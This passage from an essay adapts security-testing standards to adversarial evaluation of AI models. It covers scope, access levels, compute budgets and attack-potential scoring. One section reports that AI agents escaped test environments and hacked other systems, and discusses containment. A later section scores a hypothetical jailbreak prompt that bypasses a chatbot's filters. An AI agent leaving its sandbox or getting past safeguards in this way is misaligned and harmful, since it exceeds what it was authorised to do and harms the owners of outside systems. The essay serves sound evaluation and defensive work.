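*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from a small research group called tairc, adapts the NIST template to AI. It starts with the decision the test will inform, because a buyer checking a vendor's safety claim needs different evidence from a researcher looking for unfamiliar failures.

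The template has no fields for the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, or for sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into its answers. Evaluators also have to know whether the model's safeguards are on and whether they may fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). With these added, the fields could look like this.

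| NIST field | Entry for a model evaluation |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision that depends on the result, such as release without extra precautions |
| Scope | Exact model version, capabilities under test, routes of access |
| Assumptions and limitations | Undisclosed components; known differences from the version that users will get |
| Risks | Harm that the test itself could cause, and measures against it |
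| Personnel | Evaluators, contacts at the developer, and the person who can stop the test |
| Schedule | First and last day of access to that version |
| Test site | Where the model and its tools run, and their network connections |
| Test equipment | Scaffolding, tools and accounts, with version numbers |
| Communication and incidents | Stop conditions, people to notify, and who may authorise a restart |
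| Targets and exclude list | Services and filters that testers may probe; everything else is off limits |
| Nontechnical components | Training records, internal test reports and interviews open to evaluators |
| Technical components | Safeguards on or off, system prompt, sampling settings, fine-tuning rights, depth of internal access |
| Data handling | Storage and deletion of dangerous outputs, test questions and fine-tuned copies |
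| Reporting | Contents and dates of interim and final reports |
| Signature page | Lead evaluator and a senior manager at the developer |

The row on technical components matters most for interpreting a result. Five settings with two options each give 32 configurations, and a team that reports only the model's name could have tested any of them. If the developer won't disclose a setting, tairc recommends recording that as a limitation rather than quietly assuming a value.

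The scope should have two entries for safeguards, so that evaluators test the model both with and without its refusal training and filters. ISECOM's rule of testing first without privileges and then with them would work well here, since the gap between the two results shows how much the developer relies on its safeguards.

When AI evaluators report that a model can help make a weapon, they have to prove it without exposing usable instructions. Penetration testers have solved a version of this problem. Under PTES, they can prove that they reached confidential records by taking a screenshot of the database's structure instead of copying its contents. AI evaluators could similarly report a specialist's score for the model's output and keep the output itself in a restricted archive.

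Stop conditions should cover foreseeable accidents. tairc's examples include testers who come across personal information, trigger a connected tool or find that the test environment is less isolated than they thought. The rules should also specify whether testers who confirm a severe problem may keep exploring it or must save the evidence and wait.

### How much of the model testers can reach

"Depth of internal access" is too vague to audit without agreed levels. The EU's Code of Practice provides for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes levels that combine three separate factors: access to the model, information about it, and the time evaluators get. Each level includes everything in the one before.

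| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions from earlier in training, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | System prompt, available tools, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control of sampling, probabilities of output tokens, filter responses | Tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
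| AL3, white-box | The model's internal states and training signals, custom training objectives, the filters themselves | Contents of datasets, scaffold design, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access can reveal abilities that questions alone would miss. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. If the answer is short and the evaluator can see token probabilities, they can calculate the answer's probability directly. Fine-tuning may also bring out harmful behaviour that the model otherwise suppresses.

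Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators can use token probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and details of its filters would help an attacker if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, using confidentiality agreements and giving each evaluator only the access the task requires. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers.

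AL3, which includes white-box access, is recommended for cases such as models that show a large jump in capability and whose release depends on the evaluation. A missed capability would matter most in these cases, but as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to the Code's standards: AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods. This mapping would give an auditor a list to check, but it is their own reading of the Code, and they know only what companies have published about the access they give. The labels can also mislead. AL1 is described as "minimal information", yet it includes the design of the model's filters and figures on how well they work, which Charnock and colleagues class elsewhere as substantial disclosure. Rules of engagement should therefore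 list each item of access and not just cite a level.

One kind of access can't substitute for another. A developer might offer AL2 tools but allow only a week to use them, so the evaluators may never reach fine-tuning. An auditor would therefore need to see which permissions the evaluators actually used.

### Agents that left the test environment

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month (Reuters, December 2026). Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing.

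Several rules in the security documents apply to tests like these, although none of the documents was written to govern them. ISECOM forbids testing without the owner's written permission, and PTES extends this rule to third parties. The agents' actions would have broken both rules unless the owners of the other systems had agreed in advance.

The European Commission's ban on including out-of-scope systems would be particularly useful because it doesn't depend on intent. An investigator needs only the scope document and the network logs to apply it. The ban on disrupting critical functions covers only intentional acts, so applying it to an agent would start an argument about what the agent intended.

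The NIST template would have required stop conditions, a list of people to call and a procedure for restarting. For agents, though, its exclude list would need to be rewritten to name the systems they may reach and exclude everything else. A penetration tester understands that a list of forbidden machines doesn't permit access to the rest of the internet, but it is unsafe to assume that an agent will.

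All these rules were written for people, who can be fired or sued for breaking a contract. A contract can't bind a model, and an instruction may not keep it inside the test environment. The duty therefore has to fall on the people running the test, and the environment has to enforce the boundary, for example by blocking every connection that isn't on the list of permitted ones. The TLPT regulation's kill switches apply the same idea to the testers' software. An auditor could compare the list with the network log, which might also reveal an escape that the team had missed.

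Tight containment can weaken elicitation. An agent without internet access may fail at a task it could do with a web search, which real users would allow. Evaluators can supply copies of the websites and services it needs. If that isn't possible, they should record the restriction as a limitation of the result.

### Whether rules make testers less inventive

tairc proposes rules that fix the decision, target, authority, safety limits and standard of evidence, and let testers attack however they like within those limits. Such rules restrict what the team may claim afterwards. The proposal responds to a common objection that detailed rules make tests predictable, since real attackers don't keep to a plan and the most valuable discoveries are often ones that nobody thought to write into it. The essay concedes that rules have this effect when they dictate every prompt or reward testers for sticking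 to a script.

Suppose the rules cover one version of a model with its filters on. Testers can try role play, obscure languages or thousands of automated prompts. If all these attempts fail, the team may report that this version resisted them, but not that the model lacks the ability being tested, because the filters could have hidden it.

This reply is convincing for most of the fields, since naming the model's version or the person who can stop the test doesn't rule out any method of attack. But limits on access, such as a ban on fine-tuning or a missing tool, can remove a method altogether. A developer could write a scope so narrow that a clean result was almost certain, report that scope truthfully and rely on readers to overlook the limits. tairc includes no experiment on whether teams with rules find fewer failures than teams without them, so it is hard to judge how much the rules reduce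 inventiveness.

The TLPT regulation provides a partial check on scope exclusions, because a bank must justify each one to an authority that can refuse to approve the scope. Testers who discover an unexpected route can also ask to add it during the test. An AI developer that sets its own scope and approves its own exclusions has no comparable check, even if it documents them carefully.

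## Minimum testing time, and help for testers who get stuck

Once the tester and client have agreed on the scope, they have to decide how long the testers will work. Security documents handle this in four ways. PTES leaves the time to the tester's judgement, the TLPT regulation sets a minimum, EU smartcard certification gives an expected time, and fixed-time schemes set the amount of time before the work begins.

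### Four ways to set the time

Under PTES, an experienced tester estimates the time from similar jobs, while a less experienced one rereads the emails and scan logs from the firm's earlier tests. Both then add 20 per cent for interruptions, such as a network failure or a round of meetings about a serious vulnerability, so an estimate of 20 days becomes 24. If nothing goes wrong, it would be unethical to bill the client for idle days, so the testers should use them for useful work, such as another attempt at a vulnerability they failed to exploit earlier.

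A testing firm can fit its time estimate closely to the target, but it is also trying to win the contract. It can bid low and stop early, and the client has no minimum testing time to hold it to. The intensity levels promised for the second version of *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES) might have provided one. As of September 2026, an unofficial online copy of the standard still described that version as "in the works soon", and its section on intelligence gathering contained some early work on the levels.

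The European Commission requires at least 12 weeks of active attack, and longer if the scope or the bank's complexity warrants it. It based the figure on experience with TIBER-EU tests, and wants testers to have time to go through every stage of an attack and reach their flags. Testers must run at least three scenarios, which leaves about four weeks for each if they run them one after another. Gathering intelligence about the bank typically takes another four weeks, which don't count towards the 12.

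These are calendar weeks, however, not weeks of full-time work. Three testers, the smallest external team the regulation normally allows, would put in 180 person-days if they worked full time for 12 weeks, but only 36 if each worked one day a week. The attestation would show 84 calendar days in either case. The testers must report progress every week, and the active phase ends only when the authority's test managers and the other parties agree. An attentive test manager would probably notice a part-time team, but the regulation sets no minimum number of person-days for the manager to enforce.

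ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) measures labour instead. For products that must resist the most capable attackers, testing a new chip from scratch should take about three person-months, after the laboratory has finished its vulnerability analysis. Testing a product built on an already certified chip should take one to three person-months. A laboratory may depart from these figures if it gives the certification body its reasons. This version was not yet legally binding when ENISA published it. The figures help keep evaluations consistent between laboratories. A laboratory could still exaggerate how simple a chip is, or fill the time with attacks it expects to fail, and the certification body would need expertise to recognise such attacks.

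France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, introduced the first fixed-time scheme, CSPN. ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023) sets the normal workload at 25 person-days within eight calendar weeks, plus 10 person-days if essential security functions rely on cryptography. ANSSI can change this workload, and a laboratory can propose a change if it can justify one, for example because the product uses proprietary protocols. The total must stay between 15 and 60 person-days.

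The manufacturer may not update the product during the evaluation and doesn't learn the results until ANSSI has validated them, so it can't patch flaws as the laboratory finds them. Under ANSSI's *Critères pour l'évaluation en vue d'une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024), setting up the test platform isn't part of the evaluation, so a difficult installation shouldn't use up the testing days. AI evaluators would benefit from the same rule, because they can lose days to broken tools before elicitation starts.

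With a fixed budget, manufacturers can predict the cost, and readers know how much work went into a clean result. A manufacturer could game it by submitting a product with so many functions that testers can examine each only briefly in 25 days. ANSSI can respond by raising the budget, refusing a product description that misrepresents how people use the product, or requiring the laboratory to do more work.

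| Approach | Figure | What it buys | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's estimate | None, but add 20 per cent | A price that fits the target | Bid low and stop early |
| Minimum duration | 12 calendar weeks | Time for a slow, covert attack through every stage | Use a part-time team |
| Expected workload | About 3 person-months for a new chip | Similar depth at different laboratories | Call the chip simple, or choose easy tests |
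| Fixed budget | 25 person-days, adjustable from 15 to 60 | A predictable cost and a clear limit on the claim | Spread the days over too many functions |

According to ANSSI and BSI's *Strengthening Cybersecurity with Fixed Time Cybersecurity Certification of IT-Products* (2022), the time budget should match the strength of the expected attacker. (BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, has run a similar scheme since 2021.) The European standard EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*, takes the same approach, and whoever runs a scheme sets the number of days for each task after a risk assessment. According to a note in the standard, fixed-time schemes are unlikely to cope with attackers in the top two of its four classes.

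That warning is about access to documentation as well as time. Smartcard laboratories test against the strongest attackers in about three person-months, or roughly 60 working days, which is also the upper limit for CSPN. But EN 17640 explains that evaluators would probably need detailed documentation to keep up with such attackers. Access matters for AI models too, since a sixty-day test with fine-tuning rights is very different from one with only a chat window.

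### How a leg-up works

Testers can fail to get into a system even when they have plenty of time. The TLPT regulation addresses this with leg-ups, which give testers information or access when they can't advance on their own.

Suppose a bank's testers plan to break in by sending forged emails to its treasury staff. Before the attack begins, they write a test plan describing each route they expect to take, the leg-ups they might need and the deadlines for supplying them. They might propose that the bank's control team give them an ordinary employee's login if the emails have failed by the end of week four. The testers discuss the proposals with the control team, the intelligence provider and the authority's test managers. The control team and the authority must then approve the plan.

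If the testers have not succeeded by the end of week four, they ask for the login. The European Commission allows a leg-up only where testers have no other reasonable way forward, but it accepts a lack of time or resources as a cause. The control team must supply planned leg-ups promptly. If the testers need unplanned help, such as the name of the server that holds payment files, the control team and the test managers must both approve it.

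With the login, the testers might reach the payment system in three weeks. The bank would already know that its staff had resisted four weeks of forged emails, and because of the leg-up it would also learn that an intruder with one employee's password could do great damage. After the test, the testers list every leg-up in their report, and the bank lists them again in its summary for the authority. But the attestation doesn't have to mention leg-ups, so a reader who sees only that document can't tell whether the testers got in unaided.

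METR (2024) allows mid-run patches for spurious failures, including runs that stopped early because someone set the wrong token or time limit. These patches also keep evaluators from mistaking a lack of time for a lack of ability. Spurious failures can be common. When METR classified 152 failed agent runs from its 2024 evaluation of GPT-4o, it found that 78 were spurious, 68 reflected real limits, and six were trade-offs.

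The two practices differ when the obstacle is real. A leg-up gets testers past a defence they failed to breach. METR leaves a real failure uncorrected in the final test, unless the evaluators decided during development to patch failures of that kind. This gives a fair score for the whole task, but it leaves the stages after the failure untested.

The loss is greatest on long chains of tasks. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, and the steps were independent, it would finish the whole chain about 3 per cent of the time. Evaluators would see many failures and learn little about the last ten steps. They could instead give a stuck model the password it failed to find, let it continue, and report its aided and unaided scores separately. The aided score would matter a great deal if the likely attacker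 were a person who could do the missing step without the model's help.

METR's patches also have weaker controls. The evaluators decide on their own patches, and METR's list of what the final report should contain has no separate entry for them. A careless patch could do part of the task for the model. Evaluators could borrow the TLPT rules by agreeing in advance on the kinds of help allowed, naming someone else to approve exceptions, and logging what help the model received and at which step.

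### How scores rise with effort

One set of experiments gives some idea of how much computation a test needs. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than usual and let them submit more than one answer. When a run grew too long for the model's context, a summary replaced the earlier part. Their main experiment covered six models and five benchmarks.

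| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) | Still rising at the largest budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Yes, for most of the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Only one or two of six models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | Yes, for all six models |
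| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | For some models |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | No |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's data on 71 short hacking challenges, on which all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens. On its simulated network attacks, AISI found gains of up to 59 per cent between 10 and 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

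More attempts helped on every benchmark. Scores rose from the first submission to the best one in a run by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they weren't. Evaluators should therefore ask what feedback an attacker would get. A hacker sees at once whether a break-in has worked, while someone following bad laboratory instructions may not find out for weeks.

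The number of fresh attempts also affects whether a test finds a capability. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An evaluator who made a single attempt would have had about a 70 per cent chance of recording a failure.

The budget can also change a headline figure severalfold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures hacking tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. AISI still uses the lower limit to compare models, because without it the latest ones succeed too often for the figure to be calculated, but it accepts that the limit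 understates what they can do. A low fixed budget may be fine for ranking models, but it's a poor basis for concluding that a model is safe.

Extra tokens don't always help. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) made five models keep working until they had used a set budget. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, but sometimes it fell from the start. As a run grew longer, the accumulated history interfered with the model's reasoning, and it failed on problems it had solved in shorter runs.

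Part of the disagreement is about scoring. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer at any point in a run, and when they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Their more generous rule is appropriate if an attacker can recognise a working answer, but it overstates the danger from one who can't.

The effect of higher spending also depends on the type of work. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), it raised success on a set of hacking challenges but did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive exercise. A budget that is ample for one capability may therefore be too small for another, so a single minimum for all tests would be hard to justify.

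### Stopping when the curve flattens

Evaluators could raise the budget until the score stops improving, instead of choosing a budget in advance. AISI is using this idea to develop "minimum informative budgets", by checking whether extra computation still lets a model solve harder tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues provide a formula that could serve as the test, although they use it only to describe their curves. Let *y*(*B*) be the score in percentage points at budget *B*. The rate of improvement at the end of the test is

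*g* = [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

The growth rate, *g*, is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add to a model's score if the latest trend continued. Growth is called weak when *g* is below 1. If a model scores 40 per cent at 25 million tokens and 43 per cent at 50 million, *g* is about 10, and the evaluators should continue. If the first score is 42.8 per cent instead, *g* is about 0.7, and they could stop.

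An auditor could calculate *g* without running any new tests. *Beyond Success Rate* drew its curves by taking finished runs and applying lower limits afterwards, which needs only logs that show when each success came. (The result may differ slightly from a true low-budget run, since an agent that knows it has few tokens may work differently.)

The threshold is very strict on a large test and too easy to pass on a small one. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, *g* stays below 1 only if at most one of the 355 runs first succeeds in the second half of its budget. With 22 questions, one run of each, and a true improvement rate of 5 points per tenfold increase in budget, there is about a 72 per cent chance that doubling the budget will produce no new successes and the curve will look flat. A stopping rule therefore needs a minimum number of runs.

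A curve can also be flat because the test is poor. A time limit or a bad scaffold can hold a model at the same score however many tokens it gets. On The Last Ones, the scores of the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off. The rule would treat these two models alike, although the oldest had probably reached the limit of its ability at a low score and the newest was already completing most of the steps.

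Some curves stay flat and then jump. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only complete successes would have seen none at 10 or 20 million tokens and would have stopped too soon. Evaluators can reduce this problem by counting completed steps, and by setting a minimum budget before they see the curve, based on how long the task takes a person.

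The opposite problem is a curve that keeps rising until the money runs out, as happened with the hacking challenges. Evaluators should then report the score as a lower bound, along with *g*. They might also estimate the score at a larger budget, and AISI is developing methods for this.

Smartcard laboratories already have rules for such estimates. They seldom attack a product for more than three months, but they may conclude that an attack would take longer than four months. ENISA requires them to support this extrapolation with measurements or analysis, not intuition or a lucky success. If the manufacturer challenges a well-founded estimate, the laboratory must do extra tests in addition to all the scheduled ones. An AI guideline could allow forecasts on similar terms, but a developer will usually be happy with a low estimate, so someone else needs the right to challenge it.

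### Which unit to use

**Staff hours** cover work that doesn't appear in machine logs, such as reading transcripts and redesigning a scaffold. But they are the easiest unit to inflate, and a novice's hour counts the same as an expert's.

**Tokens** are recorded automatically, but published tests may limit output tokens, turns or clock time, and McFadyen and colleagues had to convert these limits into total tokens to compare them. Newer models also needed fewer output tokens to solve a task on four of six benchmarks, so the same limit can be stricter for some models than for others. A team could meet a token minimum by letting a model repeat itself. To discourage this, McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a second model judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent.

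**Attempts** are easy to count if the report distinguishes a fresh start from another answer in the same run. But the number of attempts means little without a budget for each one. If each attempt is limited to 1,000 tokens, none of a thousand attempts could finish a task that takes 30 million.

**Fine-tuning computation** needs its own entry because fine-tuning changes the model and doesn't just give it longer to work. An auditor can check the amount used against training logs. However, a large training run on badly chosen examples may achieve less than a small run on good ones.

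**Money** is the only one of these units that covers all the others and can be compared directly with an attacker's budget. But prices fall, and a developer pays less to run its own model than its customers do, so a rule stated in money would need a dated price list that applied to everyone.

It is probably best to set the overall level of effort in money, based on what the relevant attacker could spend, and to check it through tokens, attempts and training logs. Staff hours would be counted separately, because if evaluators could freely trade them for tokens, a developer could meet the rule by leaving a bad scaffold running over a weekend.

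### When agents do the testing

Person-days were always a rough measure of testing, but one tester could do only so much in a day. AI agents remove that limit. A tester can now run fifty agents overnight, read the results in the morning, and log the same day's work as a colleague who typed every command. Two laboratories could therefore comply with the same 25-day budget while doing vastly different amounts of testing.

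Attackers gain in the same way, which undermines any budget based on how many days of skilled labour they have. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and models can now complete it alone. According to AISI, the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get better results from a larger token budget. An amateur can therefore pay for tokens to do some of the work that once took a specialist's time.

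The number of tokens equivalent to an hour of human work also changes over time. In 2024, METR found that agents' results improved less than people's when both were given a larger budget, while AISI now finds that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones did. AISI had earlier estimated that the length of hacking task a model can handle was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold in a year. At larger budgets, the recent trend is about 60 per cent steeper. A CSPN certificate is valid for three years, so a workload that matched the expected attacker when the certificate was issued could be far too small before it expires.

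It might be possible to convert the old figures into token budgets. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person an hour takes a model millions of tokens, and that a week's work takes billions. On that scale, 25 person-days would become at least several billion tokens. But AISI has tested the relationship only for hacking and software engineering, and the results vary considerably around the trend. Anyone using this conversion would also have to revise it with each generation of models.

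Calendar minimums still make sense for covert tests of a bank. The attacker, human or not, has to move slowly to stay unnoticed, and employees need time to open the forged emails. Nobody is watching for intruders during an elicitation exercise, so a minimum of 12 weeks, or the EU Code's 20 business days, can only give people time to study and fix failures. If agents take over much of that work as well, the dates will be an even weaker measure of effort. An auditor would then need separate records of what the people and the agents did, including the number of agents, the tokens each one used, and the failures that a person read.

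## Scoring how hard an attack is

An attack may require rare skills, confidential design documents or expensive laboratory equipment as well as time and computation. Common Criteria evaluators give an attack points for each of these factors and add them up. The total, called the attack potential, is higher for harder attacks. A product passes only if every attack that works against it scores at least a set minimum.

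AI guidelines could include a number like this. The EU's Code of Practice does not specify the resources of its "misuse actors", and a table of points is one way to specify them.

### The general table

Laboratories take the points for most products from Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual for evaluators.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
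| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the vulnerability, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient attacker knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and how to devise new attacks. "Multiple experts" means experts in quite different fields, such as chip manipulation and cryptography. Restricted knowledge is information the manufacturer shares under a confidentiality agreement, and critical knowledge is information only a few of its employees have.

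The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. Access is easy if the attacker needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies. It is difficult if the attacker needs at least a month or at least 100 copies. If an attack takes two weeks but the system changes its key every week, evaluators treat the attack as infeasible because the key changes before the attack can finish.

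An attacker can often trade one factor for another, for instance by hiring an expert to save time, so evaluators score the combination with the lowest total. They give no points for motivation, because they can seldom use it to work out how likely an attack is. The total therefore measures only how difficult an attack is.

The manual works through an attack on a system whose users log in with a pass number of four to six digits. Evaluators assume the worst case, four digits. The system rejects repeated digits and runs such as 4567, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possible numbers. It locks after six wrong guesses but resets the count every five minutes, so an attacker can safely make five guesses in that time. On average, the attacker needs 2,513 minutes, or about 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment could do this within a week, and the manual gives the attack 1 point. (It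 also describes the attacker's access as "easy", which is worth a point in its own table, so the total should perhaps be 2. That makes no difference here, but near a threshold it could decide whether a product passes.)

### From points to a pass or a fail

The manufacturer chooses one of five grades of vulnerability analysis, labelled AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 in the Common Criteria. The grade sets how strong an attacker the product must resist and how thoroughly the evaluators must look for weaknesses.

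| Grade | Attacker resisted | Minimum score, general table | Minimum score, smartcard table | How evaluators search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | 10 | 16 | Public sources |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | 10 | 16 | Unstructured analysis |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 14 | 21 | Analysis focused on areas of concern |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 20 | 25 | Planned, methodical analysis |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 25 | 31 | Planned, methodical analysis |

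The evaluators list possible attacks, estimate a score for each and run penetration tests where they need to confirm the estimate. The product fails if even one attack succeeds with a score below the minimum for the level the manufacturer claimed, no matter how many harder attacks the product withstood. For example, a successful attack worth 21 points is enough to fail a product claimed to meet AVA_VAN.5.

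The same label can mean different things in the two tables. The general table labels each band by the potential an attacker needs to succeed, so a product in the "High" band, from 20 to 24 points, resists only Moderate attackers. The smartcard table labels each band by the attacker that the product resists. A buyer who sees "High" on a report therefore needs to know which table the laboratory used.

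### Finding an attack and repeating it

Smartcard laboratories score an attack in two parts and add the scores. *Identification* is the work of creating the attack and showing that it succeeds. It should produce a script, meaning step-by-step instructions for someone else. *Exploitation* is the work of repeating the attack on another card, and evaluators assume that a different attacker does this using the script. ENISA explains that people who rely on smartcard certificates need to know the two scores separately, because a script may end up on the internet.

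| Factor | Levels | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour / a day / a week / a month; over a month / four months | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3; 5 / 6 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6; 8 / 10 |
| Expertise | Layman / proficient / expert / multiple experts | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public / restricted / sensitive / critical / critical+ | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 9 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 5 / not practical |
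| Access to the product | Under 10 / 30 / 100 samples; over 100 | 0 / 1 / 2; 3 | 0 / 2 / 4; 6 |
| Equipment | None / standard / specialised / bespoke / multiple bespoke | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
| Open samples or known secrets | Public or not needed / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 5 / 9 | Not allowed |

ENISA separates the equipment levels mainly by purchase price. Standard equipment costs up to €10,000, specialised equipment up to €200,000, and bespoke equipment more. If any factor is "not practical", the product counts as resistant to that attack by High attackers.

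In one invented attack, an expert spends three weeks finding a sequence of commands that makes a card skip its PIN check. She uses restricted documents and a costly oscilloscope, but afterwards anyone with a card reader can repeat the attack in under an hour. In a second invented attack, an expert with the same resources takes five days to work out how to read a card's key from its electromagnetic emissions. Each card has its own key, so a later attacker needs some training, similar equipment and another five days of measurements for every card.

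| Factor | PIN attack: find | PIN attack: repeat | Key attack: find | Key attack: repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Expertise | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Subtotal | 13 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **15** | | **22** |

On time alone, the PIN attack scores 3 points and the key attack 6, although the PIN attack took much longer to discover. The PIN attack totals 15 points, so a card vulnerable to it would fail at every grade. A card vulnerable to the key attack could still pass at AVA_VAN.3. The general table would instead rate the PIN attack as harder, with 17 points to the key attack's 15. It counts the three weeks of discovery but has no separate score for repeating the attack, so it does not account for the next thief needing only a card reader.

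If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, the evaluators generally award no exploitation points, because the script already contains the key. An attack that took an expert nearly a month with sensitive documents and specialised equipment would then score only 15 points.

ENISA acknowledges that full sharing of the script is a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves. After a date set by the certification body, an established type of attack also no longer earns identification points for the time and skill spent inventing it.

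### Scoring a bypass of a model's safeguards

The split suits AI models well, because a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is already a script. Suppose an expert spends three weeks writing a prompt that makes a chatbot answer questions its filters should block, and the developer bans 12 of her accounts in that time. The banned accounts can take the place of the cards that a smartcard attacker destroys. The scores below are illustrative, since ENISA designed the table for cards and nobody has calibrated it for models.

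| Factor | Finding the prompt | Reusing it unchanged | Reusing it after the developer starts blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accounts | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Subtotal | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| **Total with finding** | | **12** | **19** |

If the prompt keeps working, anyone can paste it in, and the total of 12 is too low for a rating. In the last column, the developer blocks copies of the prompt. A new user then needs several hours, some skill and perhaps a dozen accounts to find a variation that works. The total rises to 19, enough for a Basic rating, though the original prompt was no harder to discover. A developer can therefore improve its score by responding quickly, and an evaluator who tests only whether an expert can break the safeguards would miss the improvement.

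ENISA makes a similar point about stolen cards. If a bank deactivates a card's individual key within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week isn't practical. If the card holds a key for the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. A prompt for a hosted model is like the individual key, because the developer can block it. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw them, so even a slow attack can be worthwhile.

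The master-key rule also applies when the prompt produces dangerous instructions that are useful to everyone. The first attacker can share those instructions, so nobody else needs the prompt, the accounts or even the model, and exploitation should score zero. The prompt has value beyond the instructions only when each user needs an answer to a different question.

Evaluators often get help that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without its filters. Smartcard laboratories similarly use *open samples*, special copies of the card on which evaluators can run their own software or bypass countermeasures. These can speed up the search for a weak spot. The evaluators then calculate two scores. One estimates how hard the attack would be without the open sample. The other rates the work they actually did and adds points for how hard the sample would be to obtain. The lower score normally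 counts. If the two differ widely, the evaluators must investigate why.

Suppose our expert had developed her prompt in four days on an unfiltered copy that the developer tightly controls. Time would score 2, expertise 5, equipment 1 and the "sensitive" open sample 5, for an identification total of 13. Her estimate for an outsider without the copy was 10, so 10 would stand. But a similar model with weaker safeguards might be free to download. ENISA calls the smartcard equivalent a "sibling product" and lowers the open-sample points when one is available. If attackers already knew that the downloadable model would work as a substitute, the open sample would score 0 and identification would drop to 8.

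Testers also have to discount their own experience. A laboratory may have a ready-made procedure from an earlier evaluation, but it must rate the attack as if an outsider were doing it. AI testers with a private library of successful prompts would need the same rule, or they would rate every bypass as easier than it is for an outsider.

### What a high score means for a hidden ability

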